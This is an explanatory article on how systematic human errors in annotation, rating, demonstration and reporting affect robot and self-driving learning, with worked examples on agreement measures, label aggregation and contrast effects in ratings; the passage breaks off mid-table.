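# Human cognitive biases in the labels and reports used to train and inform robots

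## How people's judgements reach a learning robot

A learning robot gets its behaviour from data instead of rules a programmer wrote, and people supply or judge much of that data. They outline pedestrians in camera images, score a robot's attempt to fold a shirt, take over the controls when it fumbles, and tell it where they last saw something it is looking for. Since the 1970s psychologists have documented many ways such judgements go wrong in a predictable direction. Researchers in robot learning have mostly set those findings aside. Gombolay (2024), in *Human-Robot Alignment through Interactivity and Interpretability*, complained that researchers typically treat people as oracles, free of any cognitive bias.

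The effect of a human error on a robot depends on the kind of judgement the person gave and how the learning algorithm (the learner) used it. The examples here are a household robot that folds laundry and tidies kitchens, and a self-driving car.

### What people supply

*Human-Interactive Robot Learning* (Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, 2025) sorts the ways people teach robots into demonstration, correction, evaluation and ranking. Working systems also use labels on sensor data, sightings from the field, and reports of what went wrong, which people don't provide as lessons.

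An annotator labels sensor data by marking what is in it, for example by drawing a box round a pedestrian. Driving data sets such as NAVSIM come with boxes round the moving road users. *NoRD* (2026) tested a driving model on NAVSIM's 120 hours of city traffic. Software now produces many of these labels, and people check or filter the result. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the self-driving company Waymo searched 6.4 million miles of driving logs for rare and difficult scenes. Automatic labels narrowed the logs to 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of that. For household robots, the labels are often text. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot model on recordings in which each stretch has a description such as "open the fridge door". Annotators also marked the stretches where the robot made a mistake, such as a missed grasp.

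A rater judges a whole attempt. The simplest rating is a yes-or-no success label; for π0.7, each episode also has a quality score from 1 to 5. Waymo's raters follow a stricter scheme. They choose three possible five-second paths through a traffic scene from a small software-generated set, and start each path at 10 points. They deduct 2 points for a fault of safety, legality or reaction time and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency, and may deduct more at their discretion when faults accumulate. A formula then grades a driving model by how close its planned path is to the paths the raters scored. Xu and colleagues introduced this Rater Feedback Score as a benchmark, and *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) still used it as one this October. (A VLA, or vision-language-action model, turns camera images and written instructions into movements.) The driving model Poutine also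 used the score as its reward in training, and the October study used 120 of the 478 rated scenes as training data.

People often find it easier to say which of two attempts went better than to score either one. For *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) had evaluators at seven universities run two robot control programs back to back on the same task, without knowing which was which, and name the better one. They used 612 such comparisons to rank seven programs. For *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) needed far more comparisons to train a reward model, a learned function that scores behaviour, so they used software to generate them. The software pairs a successful recording with a failed one, or a recording with a partly rewound copy of itself, with the better one assumed in advance. Human judgement still enters indirectly, when someone labels a recording as expert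 or failed.

In a demonstration, a person does the task, either by steering the robot's arms remotely or by driving the car while it records. Household robot models still learned mainly from demonstrations in late 2025, according to *π\*0.6* (2025) by Physical Intelligence, the company that also built π0.7. In a correction, an operator watches the robot work, takes over when it errs, and shows it how to recover. Physical Intelligence reports that takeovers on robots packing orders in customers' warehouses also supply training data for the next version of the model. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), on a humanoid robot for shops, counts every human correction as a good action, whatever value the learner's own estimate gives it. This is sound only to the extent that the corrections are good, and Physical Intelligence notes that their quality depends on the operator stepping in at the right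 moment and then acting well.

People also report what they have seen. *HARPS* (2021) treats a person as a sensor who volunteers sightings or answers the robot's questions. The robot has to know how accurate and available that person is. Some newer systems accept more free-form reports. In a simulated search for missing people, *A Joint LLM and Optimization Agent Solution for Drone Scheduling* (2026) has a language model read written clues and list the 50 most promising of 784 map cells. Every other cell gets priority zero for that round.

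People write incident reports after the fact, as when a safety driver explains a hard stop or a householder describes how the robot broke a glass. RoboArena's evaluators do something similar when they explain in their own words why they preferred one program. A language model then condenses their comments into a report on each program's strengths and weaknesses, with links to the videos so that engineers can check the claims.

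### What the learner does with it

The plainest use is to fit the labels directly. Ai and colleagues adjust their model's internal weights, written θ, to make this quantity as large as possible:

average over the data of log π_θ(a | o, C)

Here a is the recorded stretch of movement, o is what the robot's cameras and joints registered just before it, and C is the context, which consists of the instruction, the text labels, the quality score and the mistake mark. π_θ(a | o, C) is the probability that the model assigns to that movement in that situation, and the logarithm turns a product of many probabilities into a sum. The expression has no term for the chance that a label is wrong. Once the robot is in use, its operators put "quality 5, no mistakes" into the context, and the model produces the movements that went with a 5 in training. If annotators gave 5s to quick, crumpled folding, the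 model will produce quick, crumpled folding when operators request top quality.

Comparisons need a step in between, because a statement that A beat B is not yet a score. The learner assumes that some reward r lies behind the choices and that people follow it imperfectly:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(β(r(A) − r(B)))

P is the probability that a rater picks attempt A over attempt B, and r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two attempts, which the learner has to estimate. The logistic function, logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and gives one half at x = 0. β, the rationality parameter, sets how closely choices follow the reward. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) explains that the rater chooses at random when β = 0, and always picks the better option as β grows without limit. If A's reward is one unit higher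 than B's, raters choose A 73% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99% of the time at β = 5. The learner uses the raters' choices to find the rewards that make those choices most probable.

The formula depends only on the product of β and the reward difference, so we can't tell a careful rater with weak preferences from a careless one with strong preferences by their choices alone. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating β requires knowing some reward in advance, and that the usual practice amounts to setting β to 1.

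Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend the same idea to any human input. They treat the input as a choice from a set of options, with each option's probability proportional to e^(β × reward). With two options, this reduces to the logistic formula. For a demonstration, the set is every path the person could have taken. For a press of the off switch, the options are pressing it and leaving the robot alone. They point out that nobody writes the set down in cases like these. The learner has to guess what the person was choosing among, and a wrong guess can distort the inferred reward.

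For a sighting the learner uses Bayes' rule. Sitdhipol, Sukprasongdee and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial Language Likelihood Grounding Network for Bayesian Fusion of Human-Robot Observations*, apply it to spoken descriptions of where something is. With the time steps left out, it reads:

p(X | S) = p(S | X) · p(X) / Σ p(S | X′) · p(X′)

X is a possible location and S is what the person said. p(X) is the robot's belief that the thing is at X before the report, and p(X | S) is its belief afterwards. p(S | X) is the probability that the person would say S if the thing were at X. The denominator sums over all possible locations X′ so that the new beliefs add up to 1.

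Suppose the household robot is looking for a set of keys that is equally likely to be in any of four rooms, so each room has a probability of 0.25, and someone says the keys are in the kitchen. How much this report should raise the kitchen's probability depends on the person's hit rate, which is how often they say "kitchen" when the keys are there, and their false-alarm rate, which is how often they say it when the keys are elsewhere. *RPT* (2026) uses the same two rates for a robot's own sensor. With a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, the kitchen's probability rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.075), or 73%. With a false-alarm rate of 0.3, the same report raises it to only 47%.

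The result therefore depends on where p(S | X) comes from. Sitdhipol and colleagues showed 56 crowdworkers maps with a marked spot and asked, yes or no, whether phrases such as "next to" or "in front of" fitted it. The answers measure how loosely people use those phrases, but not how often a witness is mistaken about what they saw, because the workers could see the spot as they answered.

### Random error and shared error

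Each of these calculations works well with one kind of human error and badly with another. Suppose 100 annotators judge the distance to a pedestrian 10 m from the car, and their errors are independent, with a spread (standard deviation) of 0.5 m. Some guess high and others low, so the average of all 100 will typically be off by 0.5/√100 = 0.05 m. This random error in the average shrinks as more annotators are added.

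If every annotator also overestimates by 0.3 m, perhaps because the camera's wide lens makes things look farther away, the average settles near 10.3 m however many people answer. In general, the expected squared error of the average is b² + s²/n, where b is the shared error, s the independent spread and n the number of annotators. Adding annotators reduces only the second term. With these figures, the shared term is already the larger of the two with three annotators, so a project gains very little by paying for the other 97. The extra annotators also make the average look more precise, although it is still about 0.3 m too high.

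Comparisons behave the same way. Suppose a robot's owner values folded shirt A, which is neat but slow to fold, one unit of reward above shirt B, which is quick to fold but crumpled. Raters with β = 1 pick A 73% of the time. Tired raters with β = 0.5 pick it 62% of the time, which is a weaker signal, but more comparisons will still confirm that A is better. If the raters instead have β = 1 but all give B a bonus of 1.5 units for speed, which the owner does not care about, the gap becomes −0.5. Only 38% then choose A, so the learner ranks the shirts in the wrong order, and more comparisons reinforce the mistake. Adjusting a single β for all the data can't fix this, because it changes the size of the inferred gap but not its sign. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) makes the general point that a fixed β in learning from human feedback treats every departure from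 the reward as uniform random noise.

### Cognitive bias, and the dispute over it

Shared error can come from a badly worded instruction or a miscalibrated screen, but it can also come from a cognitive bias in human judgement itself. Gulati, Lozano and colleagues (2022), in *BIASeD*, define a cognitive bias as "a systematic pattern of deviation from rationality" and put the number catalogued since the 1950s at about 200. "Rationality" is a contested word, so here a cognitive bias means a systematic departure of human judgement from a stated standard, in a predictable direction. Londoño, Hurtado and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Bias in Robot Learning*, use "bias" differently, to mean a tendency to treat some groups of people unfairly, and a robot can have either problem without the other.

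Some psychologists do not consider these patterns defects. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) recounts an argument by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer. He holds that people judge by heuristics, or rules of thumb, which work well in the settings where people normally use them and cause errors in settings that do not suit them. Gulati and colleagues partly agree, noting that heuristics are sometimes as effective as complex decision rules and take much less effort. According to Kliegr and colleagues, most researchers take a middle position, that biases are faulty by-products of mental processes that otherwise work.

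Gigerenzer's objection is only partly reassuring for someone who collects data for a robot. Labelling video frames at a desk is hardly a natural setting, and a rule of thumb that serves a driver well may fail an annotator. But he is right that people are often called biased without any statement of what they should have answered. A driver who sees every pedestrian as a little nearer than they are is wrong every time when checked against a laser range measurement. If the standard is avoiding collisions, though, her error may be worth keeping, since braking early does less harm than braking late.

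Real driving data show the same ambiguity. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) scored large numbers of alternative paths through recorded traffic scenes and found that 61.30% of the scenes contained a path with a better score than the human driver's. Of the 45,413 human paths that scored below 95 out of 100, all but 160 lost weighted points only for progress, meaning that the drivers didn't get far enough along for full marks. They may have been timid, or they may have been careful about something the formula leaves out, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

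A claim of bias therefore has to name the standard it uses, and some kinds of input have a better standard than others. A distance label can be checked against the range measurement, and a sighting against the place where the keys were found. Waymo's ratings can be checked against written deduction rules, except where the rater has discretion. For preferences, Atreya and colleagues let the evaluators decide what made one attempt better. Because no outside answer exists, those choices can be checked only for consistency, for instance by testing whether evaluators would choose the same attempt if they saw the two in the opposite order.

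Three errors matter most for robots, and each is judged against its own standard. Labelling inconsistency means that the same item gets different labels, from two people or from one person at two times. The standard is that the same item should get the same label, and departures from it count as a cognitive bias only if they tend in one direction. Hindsight bias means judging an event to have been more foreseeable once it is known to have happened. The standard is what someone could have predicted beforehand. Outcome bias, which is closely related, means judging a decision by how it turned out. Neglect of evidence reliability means drawing a conclusion from what a report says while giving too little weight to how often such reports are right. The standard is Bayes' rule, applied with the reports' hit rate and false-alarm rate.

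## Writing labelling rules and measuring agreement

An annotator may have to label a person on an electric scooter as either "pedestrian" or "cyclist", though neither word fits. The rider stands upright and has no pedals, but moves at a cyclist's speed. If annotators choose differently, the learner is trained on conflicting labels for nearly identical images. The choice matters on the road because a person walking covers about a metre and a half in a second, while someone on a scooter may cover five metres.

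*Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) draws on 19 interviews with 20 experts on data for self-driving cars. One expert recalled that nobody knew whether a pedestrian on a scooter counted as relevant. The paper sorts the errors the experts described into 18 types, of which six concern missing data, five wrong labels and seven inconsistency. Among the inconsistency errors, the experts mentioned ambiguous instructions most often, followed by disagreement between annotators and a lack of common standards. These counts measure how often the experts raised each problem, so they don't show how many labels it spoils.

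### Why careful people label differently

In one project, annotators were told to label "relevant" pedestrians, but the rules didn't define relevance, so each annotator used their own definition. A longer rulebook could define such terms, but another expert whom Saeeda and colleagues interviewed argued that nobody should have to read 140 pages before labelling. *RE for AI in Practice*, a companion paper by Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), quotes an expert who thinks this conflict can't be resolved, because guidelines can't be concise and also cover every case. The paper gives the example of a construction worker standing in the road, who may or may not count as a pedestrian.

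Telling annotators what the labels are for avoids part of this conflict. Annotators at one company said they would do better work if they knew what the data was meant to train. The scooter rider belongs with the cyclists if the label will help a car predict how people move, but one class for everybody outside a vehicle is enough if it will help the car recognise people whom a collision would injure. The purpose also determines how tightly to draw a box. An expert at a carmaker warned against underestimating an object's size, because that causes problems for collision avoidance. An annotator who knows this will include pixels that might belong to the object.

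Two teams can each follow a clear labelling rule and still produce conflicting labels. In *BMD-45*, Sharma, Mhatre and colleagues (2026) collected labels on images from traffic cameras in Bengaluru. Their boxes for two-wheelers include both the vehicle and its rider, while boxes in an older Indian driving data set usually include only the vehicle. Neither convention is wrong, but a model trained on both data sets would get contradictory boxes, and *BMD-45* leaves bicycles and motorbikes out of its comparison between the two.

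Instructions can greatly change how many objects annotators mark. *Quantifying Annotation Agreement in Object Detection with Optimal Transport* (Prokhorov and Kalinin, 2026) compares two sets of labels for a collection of acne photographs. The first has 18,983 boxes on 1,457 images, or about 13 per image. For the second, experts were told to mark more of the spots, and they drew 32,443 boxes on 1,204 of the images, or about 27 per image. The removal of poor-quality photographs may explain some of the difference, but it is unlikely to account for a doubling. The instruction "mark every pedestrian" leaves the same room for interpretation when a crowd stands at the far end of a road.

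People also differ in how bad a label has to be before they reject it. In *Automatic Labelling for Bimanual Mobile Manipulation* (2026), reviewers checked software-written descriptions of what a two-armed robot was doing. In one recording, they accepted 90.7% of the descriptions of the robot's body but only 75.6% of the descriptions of its left arm. Reviewers with annotation experience accepted fewer descriptions than those without. They may have spotted more faults or been stricter about the same ones, but we can't tell which from acceptance rates.

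A strict annotator is consistently strict. If the project assigns images at random, differences between strict and lenient annotators act much like random error across the data set as a whole. But if one strict annotator labels all the night-time scenes, the learner may learn her threshold as if it were a property of those scenes.

### Missed objects and the ceiling on scores

Some of the worst errors in driving data happen because the annotator didn't see an object, not because of how it was defined. In *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022) audited a public data set from the ride-hailing company Lyft, which a leading commercial vendor had labelled. They found errors in 32 of 46 scenes, mostly unlabelled objects, including moving vehicles within 20 metres of the car. They counted 24 unlabelled objects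 in one 15-second scene from their own organisation's data. They also found an unlabelled motorcycle, visible for less than a second between other vehicles, that their own auditors had missed.

This audit used old data, and software now draws many of the first boxes, but the method is still instructive. The team ran a detector over the scenes and looked for objects that it followed steadily from frame to frame but that nobody had boxed. They ranked these candidates by how plausible their size and speed were, and the top ten in each class included 18 of the 24 missing objects. A second annotator might have missed the same motorcycle, in which case agreement between the two people would not have exposed the error.

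Contradictory labels also make it harder to judge how well a detector works. In *Label Convergence*, Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2024) studied 5,000 images from LVIS, a collection of everyday photographs, that two people had labelled independently under the same guidelines. They scored one person's labels against the other's, as if the first set had come from a detector. They used mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and depends on finding the objects, naming them correctly and placing the boxes accurately. The human labels scored between 62.6 and 67.5, and the best detector they tested scored 66.8.

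Many of the differences would matter to a household robot. In one kitchen photograph, one annotator boxed two cupboards separately and the other drew a single box round both. They also disagreed on whether the drawer underneath was part of the cupboard, and a window was labelled as a cupboard.

A detector can exceed the human score, which Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst interpret as an upper limit on what a detector can achieve. Suppose two annotators each choose the right one of two labels 90% of the time, and err independently. They agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of objects, yet a perfect detector would agree with each of them on 90%. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst also note that a model could pass the limit by learning the habits of the group of annotators who did most of the labelling. A better score near the limit may therefore reflect either better perception or closer imitation of the annotators.

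### Agreement beyond chance

The plainest measure of consistency is the share of items on which two annotators agree. It flatters them when one class is much more common than the other. Suppose two annotators label the same 200 road users:

| | Second annotator: pedestrian | Second annotator: cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: pedestrian | 150 | 15 |
| First annotator: cyclist | 15 | 20 |

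They agree on 170 of the 200, or 85%. But each of them said "pedestrian" 165 times, which is 82.5% of the time. Two people who answered at random at that rate would both say "pedestrian" for 0.825² = 68.1% of the objects and both say "cyclist" for 0.175² = 3.1%, so they would agree on about 71% without looking. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the annotators filled:

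κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.711) / (1 − 0.711) ≈ 0.48

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The kappa here is low because the annotators agreed on only 20 of the 50 objects that at least one of them labelled "cyclist".

Kappa depends on the mix of classes as well as on the annotators. If the same two people had agreed on 85 pedestrians and 85 cyclists, and their 30 disagreements had again split evenly, their raw agreement would still be 85%, but chance agreement would fall to 50% and kappa would rise to 0.70. A project should therefore keep the whole table and be wary of comparing its kappa with one from a different kind of street.

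Researchers often confuse the two measures in published work. Saeeda and colleagues equate a kappa of 0.8 with 80% agreement between two researchers who independently sorted the interview passages. A kappa of 0.8 would mean 80% agreement only if chance agreement were zero. *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025) gives a Cohen's kappa of "85%" for two engineers who graded successful robot runs as high, medium or low quality. If that figure is a kappa, it indicates much stronger agreement than the 85% in the table above.

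Agreement is harder to measure for boxes, because each annotator's boxes must first be matched to the other's. Two boxes usually count as a match if the area they share is at least half the area they cover together. Suppose one annotator draws a 50 by 170 pixel box round the scooter rider, and another draws a 100 by 180 pixel box round the rider and scooter together. If the small box lies inside the large one, the shared fraction is 8,500/18,000 = 0.47, so the boxes do not match. They are then recorded as one missed object and one invented object, although both annotators saw the same rider.

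Prokhorov and Kalinin replace the usual threshold with a graded penalty. The penalty for pairing two boxes rises with the distance between them and is higher if their labels differ, while a box left unpaired carries a fixed penalty. An algorithm finds the pairing with the lowest total penalty. To correct for chance, they compare the average penalty between two people's labels for the same image with the average between labels for different images. When they shifted the boxes in acne photographs by increasing amounts, the agreement score fell almost perfectly in step with the shift (a rank correlation of 0.998, against 0.790 for the usual thresholded measures). They haven't shown that the score matches how serious human experts judge a disagreement to be.

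### How far people agree about robots

A robot's measured success rate depends on who or what judges its attempts. In *PROVE*, Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected human verdicts on 6,500 simulated attempts at kitchen tasks. The simulator's automatic checks matched those verdicts on only 69.09% of attempts. For example, the checks passed an attempt that left a mug on its side under the coffee dispenser, because the mug was near enough and the gripper had moved away.

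Two other papers found high human agreement. In *RoboFailAtlas* (2026), two annotators independently reviewed the same failed attempts and a third examined their differences. The paper reports 92.5% human agreement. For *RMBench* (2026), ten people used a written protocol to sort robot tasks by how much memory they require. On average they matched the designers' answers on 96% of tasks, and the lowest individual score was 80%. The paper acknowledges that a chance-corrected kappa among the ten would have been a stronger measure.

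Judging how well a robot did a task is different from judging whether it succeeded. In *Eval-Actions* (2026), experts graded the quality of robot movements, and each expert's ranking correlated with the other experts' at 0.91 on average, where 1 means an identical order. A plain success label correlated with the experts' grades at only 0.53, so a learner trained only on success and failure misses much of what the experts noticed. But a rank correlation doesn't measure differences in strictness. If one expert scores every attempt two points lower than another, their rankings still correlate perfectly, but the learner receives two different scores for the same movement.

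These numbers come from small groups using criteria that a research team had just written, so they are probably close to the best case. They also don't measure whether one person would give the same answer twice. *RoboInF* (2026) includes a small check of this, in which an annotator returned to robot videos after at least a day and picked the same frame for 22 of 24 landmarks.

### What a near miss is worth

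Raters who agree perfectly on which attempts succeeded can still disagree about how to score the failed ones. If the task is to close a fridge door, a robot that leaves it open by a finger's width has failed, and so has one that never touched it. Most people would give the first robot some credit, but how much depends on what they think it was supposed to be learning.

Georgiou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, tested this with the card game Set. The player is shown twelve cards and has to pick three that are all alike or all different in each of four features (number, shape, colour and fill). Each board had exactly one solution. A robot arm followed a script, pointing at three cards at a time, and 36 people scored each attempt from 1 to 10. The researchers told them that the scores would help the robot learn later, but didn't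 tell them how to score.

A wrong attempt can be close to right because it includes one or two of the solution cards or because it satisfies the rule for some of the four features. The team fitted a line to each person's scores and found that nine people gave significant weight only to solution cards, seven only to features, and twenty to both. So an attempt with two solution cards and no correct features would get a good score from some people and a very poor one from others.

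The researchers then used each person's fitted line to score ten million simulated boards of eight cards, and trained a separate neural network on each set of scores. The networks found the solution on new boards 62.9% of the time on average, ranging from 3.2% to 100%. Eight cards allow 56 selections, so guessing would succeed 1.8% of the time, and the network trained on the least successful scheme did little better than chance. People who knew machine learning did not produce significantly better schemes, although with 36 participants the study could have missed a moderate difference.

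The lines removed the random variation in each person's scores, so the networks learned from perfectly consistent scores and only the schemes caused the differences. The result is therefore a reason not to treat consistency as enough. It doesn't show that real raters' scores would produce so wide a spread, or that findings from a card game apply to folding shirts.

A project can avoid the problem by writing the scheme down. Lyu and colleagues fixed the penalties for each condition of a task before training. A closed door, for example, has a penalty of 0, a narrow gap 0.3 and a clearly open door 1.0. When the robot has to put an object in a cupboard, getting it inside counts for 0.7 of the score and releasing it stably for 0.3. An object that rests securely but straddles the rim has a penalty of 0.6 on the first condition and none on the second, so its completion score is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.58.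 The reward for a failed attempt is a fifth of its completion score, in this case 0.116, which keeps every failure well below a success.

In the paper's simulated training runs, graded rewards beat plain success-or-failure rewards from the same judge by a modest 2 percentage points. The judge was a trained model applying the penalty table, not a person. The penalties are still somebody's opinion about how bad a gap is, but everyone can see that opinion and change it in one place, which isn't possible when 36 raters each use their own unwritten scheme.

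### Revising the rules and allowing "unsure"

Bad rules are easiest to fix before the main labelling starts. Two people label a pilot batch independently, someone tabulates their answers as above, and the team reads the cases in the off-diagonal cells. If most of these cases are scooter riders, the rule needs a line about scooters. Sharma and colleagues ran a pilot with 568 participants to refine their class definitions, and excluded its labels from the final data.

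Agreement has to be measured on the answers annotators give before any discussion. Two annotators who talk until they agree will reach 100%, but that figure can't be used to predict how the next annotator will read the rule. Revising a rule also creates inconsistency if old labels are left unchanged. In the interviews for their companion paper, Saeeda and colleagues heard of new properties added mid-project, with finished batches sent back for correction, and of informal changes that never reached the written guidelines. A version number on every label at least shows which ones need rechecking.

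Clearer rules should produce better labels, but Saeeda and colleagues, who asked practitioners what goes wrong, did not measure how much better. Lyu and colleagues offer some evidence, from a language-and-vision model instead of people. When the model judged attempts from the instruction and the final images, it matched human verdicts on 82.52% of them. One of its errors was adding requirements that the task did not include, such as closing a cupboard door that had been open from the start. The team then gave the model the starting scene and a generated picture of the goal, and had it write up to four conditions for success in that particular kitchen before showing it the result. Agreement rose to 96.83%. Human annotators may gain less, since they already notice that the door was open at the start.

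Some items have no good answer under any rule, and an annotator who must choose will probably pick the more common class. Unsure annotators then make the same mistake, such as labelling half-hidden cyclists as pedestrians. An "unsure" option prevents this, provided the rules define when to use it. Otherwise, cautious annotators will use it far more than confident ones. Separate options for "I can't see" and "neither class fits" also help, because the first may call for a better image and the second for a new class.

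The project then has to decide how to treat these answers in training. *RoboFailAtlas* leaves an unknown field out of training and uses the rest of the record. Lyu and colleagues treat a condition that nobody can confirm as a failure and apply the full penalty. This stops a robot from earning credit for results hidden from the camera, but it also punishes some real successes. Neither treatment suits pedestrian labels well. Leaving out every doubtful case would remove the people in fog and shadow whom the car most needs to learn about.

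### Combining several people's answers

When an item has more than one label, the simplest rule is to take the majority. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 89.6% of the time, and with five it is right 94.2% of the time. But if they all misread the rule about scooters, so that each has only a 40% chance of labelling a scooter rider correctly, the majority of three is right for 35% of scooter riders and the majority of five for 32%, because the majority of a larger group is more likely to follow the misreading.

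The Bengaluru data show both effects. Between three and nine volunteers checked each image, 5.2 on average. Sharma and colleagues found that labels from two annotators matched the full group's consensus for 94.3% of objects, and labels from five for 98.2%, so a third, fourth and fifth annotator added rather little. Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's but allows more than two annotators, was about 0.86. Yet the consensus missed 15.7% of the objects that experts labelled. A detector had drawn the first boxes, which can pull people towards the same answer, and the volunteers seem to have overlooked many of the same vehicles.

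It makes sense to assign more annotators to some items than to others. Sharma and colleagues sent difficult and disputed images to more people, and chose their test images from those with the most labels. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst likewise recommend labelling part of the data several times, and put the most emphasis on consistent test data. Where volunteers are likely to make the same error, a few expert labels will reveal more than labels from five more volunteers.

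Majority vote gives a careless annotator the same say as a careful one. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates each annotator's accuracy without knowing any of the right answers. It works in a loop:

1. Start from the vote shares. An object that two of three annotators called a cyclist counts as two-thirds of a cyclist and one-third of a pedestrian.
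2. Use those shares to estimate each annotator's error rates. If the shares add up to 40 cyclists, and Anna's "cyclist" labels cover 36 of the 40, her rate for cyclists is 0.9. The same sum for pedestrians gives the rate at which she wrongly says "cyclist". The shares also give the overall proportion of cyclists.
3. Work out new probabilities for each object with Bayes' rule, using the rates from step 2.
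4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 uses this formula, with the results scaled so that the classes add up to 1:

P(class k | all labels) ∝ P(k) × product over annotators of P(that annotator's label | k)

Suppose 20% of the objects are cyclists and the rest are pedestrians. Anna says "cyclist" for 90% of cyclists and 2% of pedestrians. Ben and Carla each say it for 60% of cyclists and 10% of pedestrians. Anna calls an object a cyclist, and the other two call it a pedestrian. Multiplying the share of each class by the probabilities of these three labels gives 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0288 for cyclist and 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0130 for pedestrian. The probability that the object is a cyclist is 0.0288/0.0418, or 69%, although the majority called it a pedestrian.

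The method assumes that each object has one true class and that, given that class, the annotators err independently. Shared errors break the second assumption. If Ben and Carla both take scooter riders for pedestrians and only Anna has read the rule correctly, the loop will tend to overestimate Anna's error rate and give her labels less weight. Mixing in items with known answers guards against this, because the error rates are then estimated partly from answers that don't depend on the annotators. The method also needs enough labels from each annotator to estimate these rates, and six labelled cyclists are too few.

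### Keeping the disagreement

A majority vote or a Dawid–Skene estimate usually ends in a single label, and the learner never finds out that the annotators were split. The alternative is a soft label, which keeps the proportions. If three of five annotators say pedestrian and two say cyclist, the learner tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

0.6 × log P(pedestrian) + 0.4 × log P(cyclist)

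With the soft label, the training objective is largest when the learner gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.6, rather than the 1 that would be best with the single label "pedestrian". A car trained on the soft label can allow for both a walker's speed and a cyclist's.

There is little direct evidence that soft labels help robots. *When the Ground Truth is not True* (2023) studied people who report their daily activities afterwards, often rounding the times and misjudging the durations. In synthetic data, soft labels were closer to the truth than hard labels on several measures. Vote shares are also imprecise when there are few annotators. With five annotators, a share of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.22, so the same object could easily have received 0.4 or 0.8.

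The value of a soft label also depends on why the annotators disagreed. If two of the five were careless, the label will train the learner to be uncertain about something that is plain to see. Other evidence often shows whether this happened. If the next frame clearly shows the bicycle, the annotators who said pedestrian were wrong and the label should be corrected. If the same annotator labels the same image differently on different days, the cause is probably inattention or a case close to that person's threshold. If each annotator is consistent but they differ from one another, they are probably applying different rules, and the project should choose one rule and relabel.

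Careful labellers who share a rule and have seen all the available evidence may still disagree. A dark shape at 80 metres may be a pedestrian or a signpost, so the most accurate label is a probability, which the car can use to slow down until it has a better view. For the laundry robot, the disagreement may be about taste. If three members of a household think a shirt is folded well enough and two don't, a label of 0.6 describes nobody's opinion, and the robot would do better to keep a separate standard for each person's shirts.

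## Arranging the session so that order and suggestion do not shift answers

Even a rater with a settled idea of a well-folded shirt won't give the same shirt the same score every time. Her score depends partly on the shirt she saw before it, how the screen presents the choice, and the time of day. If many raters work under the same conditions, they share the resulting errors. Whoever arranges the session controls most of these conditions and can often vary them so that the errors cancel.

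### The attempt seen just before

A contrast effect pushes a rating away from the quality of the item seen just before. Ramesh, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment*, tested for it with programs that were learning to play Atari video games. They recruited 900 people online, 150 for each of six experiments. Each person watched two recorded games and rated each one from 1 (terrible) to 5 (excellent). The second game showed a program of middling skill, which scored about half the maximum that programs of its type can reach. The first game showed a beginner that scored a tenth of that maximum, an expert that reached it, or, for the control group, a middling program. The control group's ratings of its first game served as the baseline, because the group had not yet seen another game to compare it with.

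In Pong, Beam Rider and Breakout alike, people who had just watched the beginner rated the middling program higher than the control group did, and people who had just watched the expert rated it lower. The published test statistics imply a moderate shift. A randomly chosen person from the beginner group would rate the program higher than a randomly chosen person from the control group about two times in three (counting a tie as half), compared with one time in two if there were no effect. Watching the expert lowered ratings by a similar amount.

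The other three experiments used Pong again. With the game score visible on the screen, ratings still rose after the beginner, but the fall after the expert was no longer statistically significant. So raters who can see an objective measure may still judge by contrast. The team also used better programs as the second player. Ratings still shifted with one that had completed 60% of its training, but the effect was unclear with one at 80%. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that people could hardly tell the 80% program from the expert. That doesn't explain why the beginner also had no clear effect in that experiment. Both shifts narrowly missed significance, so the experiment may have been too small.

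These programs played Atari games, but raters see a similar sequence when a robot is in training, because its attempts improve over the weeks. Suppose a rater scores a fold as q + 0.3(q − m), where q is the fold's true quality, m is the average quality of the attempts she has seen lately, and 0.3 is an invented figure. A fold of quality 4 gets 4.6 in the first month, when m is 2, and 4.0 in the third, when m is 4. On a five-point scale, she gives the early fold a 5 and the later one a 4. A model trained on these recordings will then learn what "quality 5" means partly from early folds whose true quality is only 4.

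Ramesh and colleagues measured only the influence of the preceding video, so a drift over months is an extrapolation. They cite an earlier study in which users gave a learning program less reward as it improved. Either contrast or waning interest would produce that pattern.

### What skewed ratings did in training

To test how such drift affects learning, Ramesh and colleagues trained programs on simulated ratings. They multiplied each reward from the game by a factor that started at 1 and fell as the program's best score rose, as if a trainer were becoming harder to please. The factor fell either linearly or exponentially. In some runs it changed only once, halfway through training, and in others it changed at every new best score. The table shows the average game score at the end of training.

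| Game | No skew | Straight line, once | Exponential, once | Straight line, every new best | Exponential, every new best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 15.4 | 16.0 | 4.1 | −20.3 | −6.8 |
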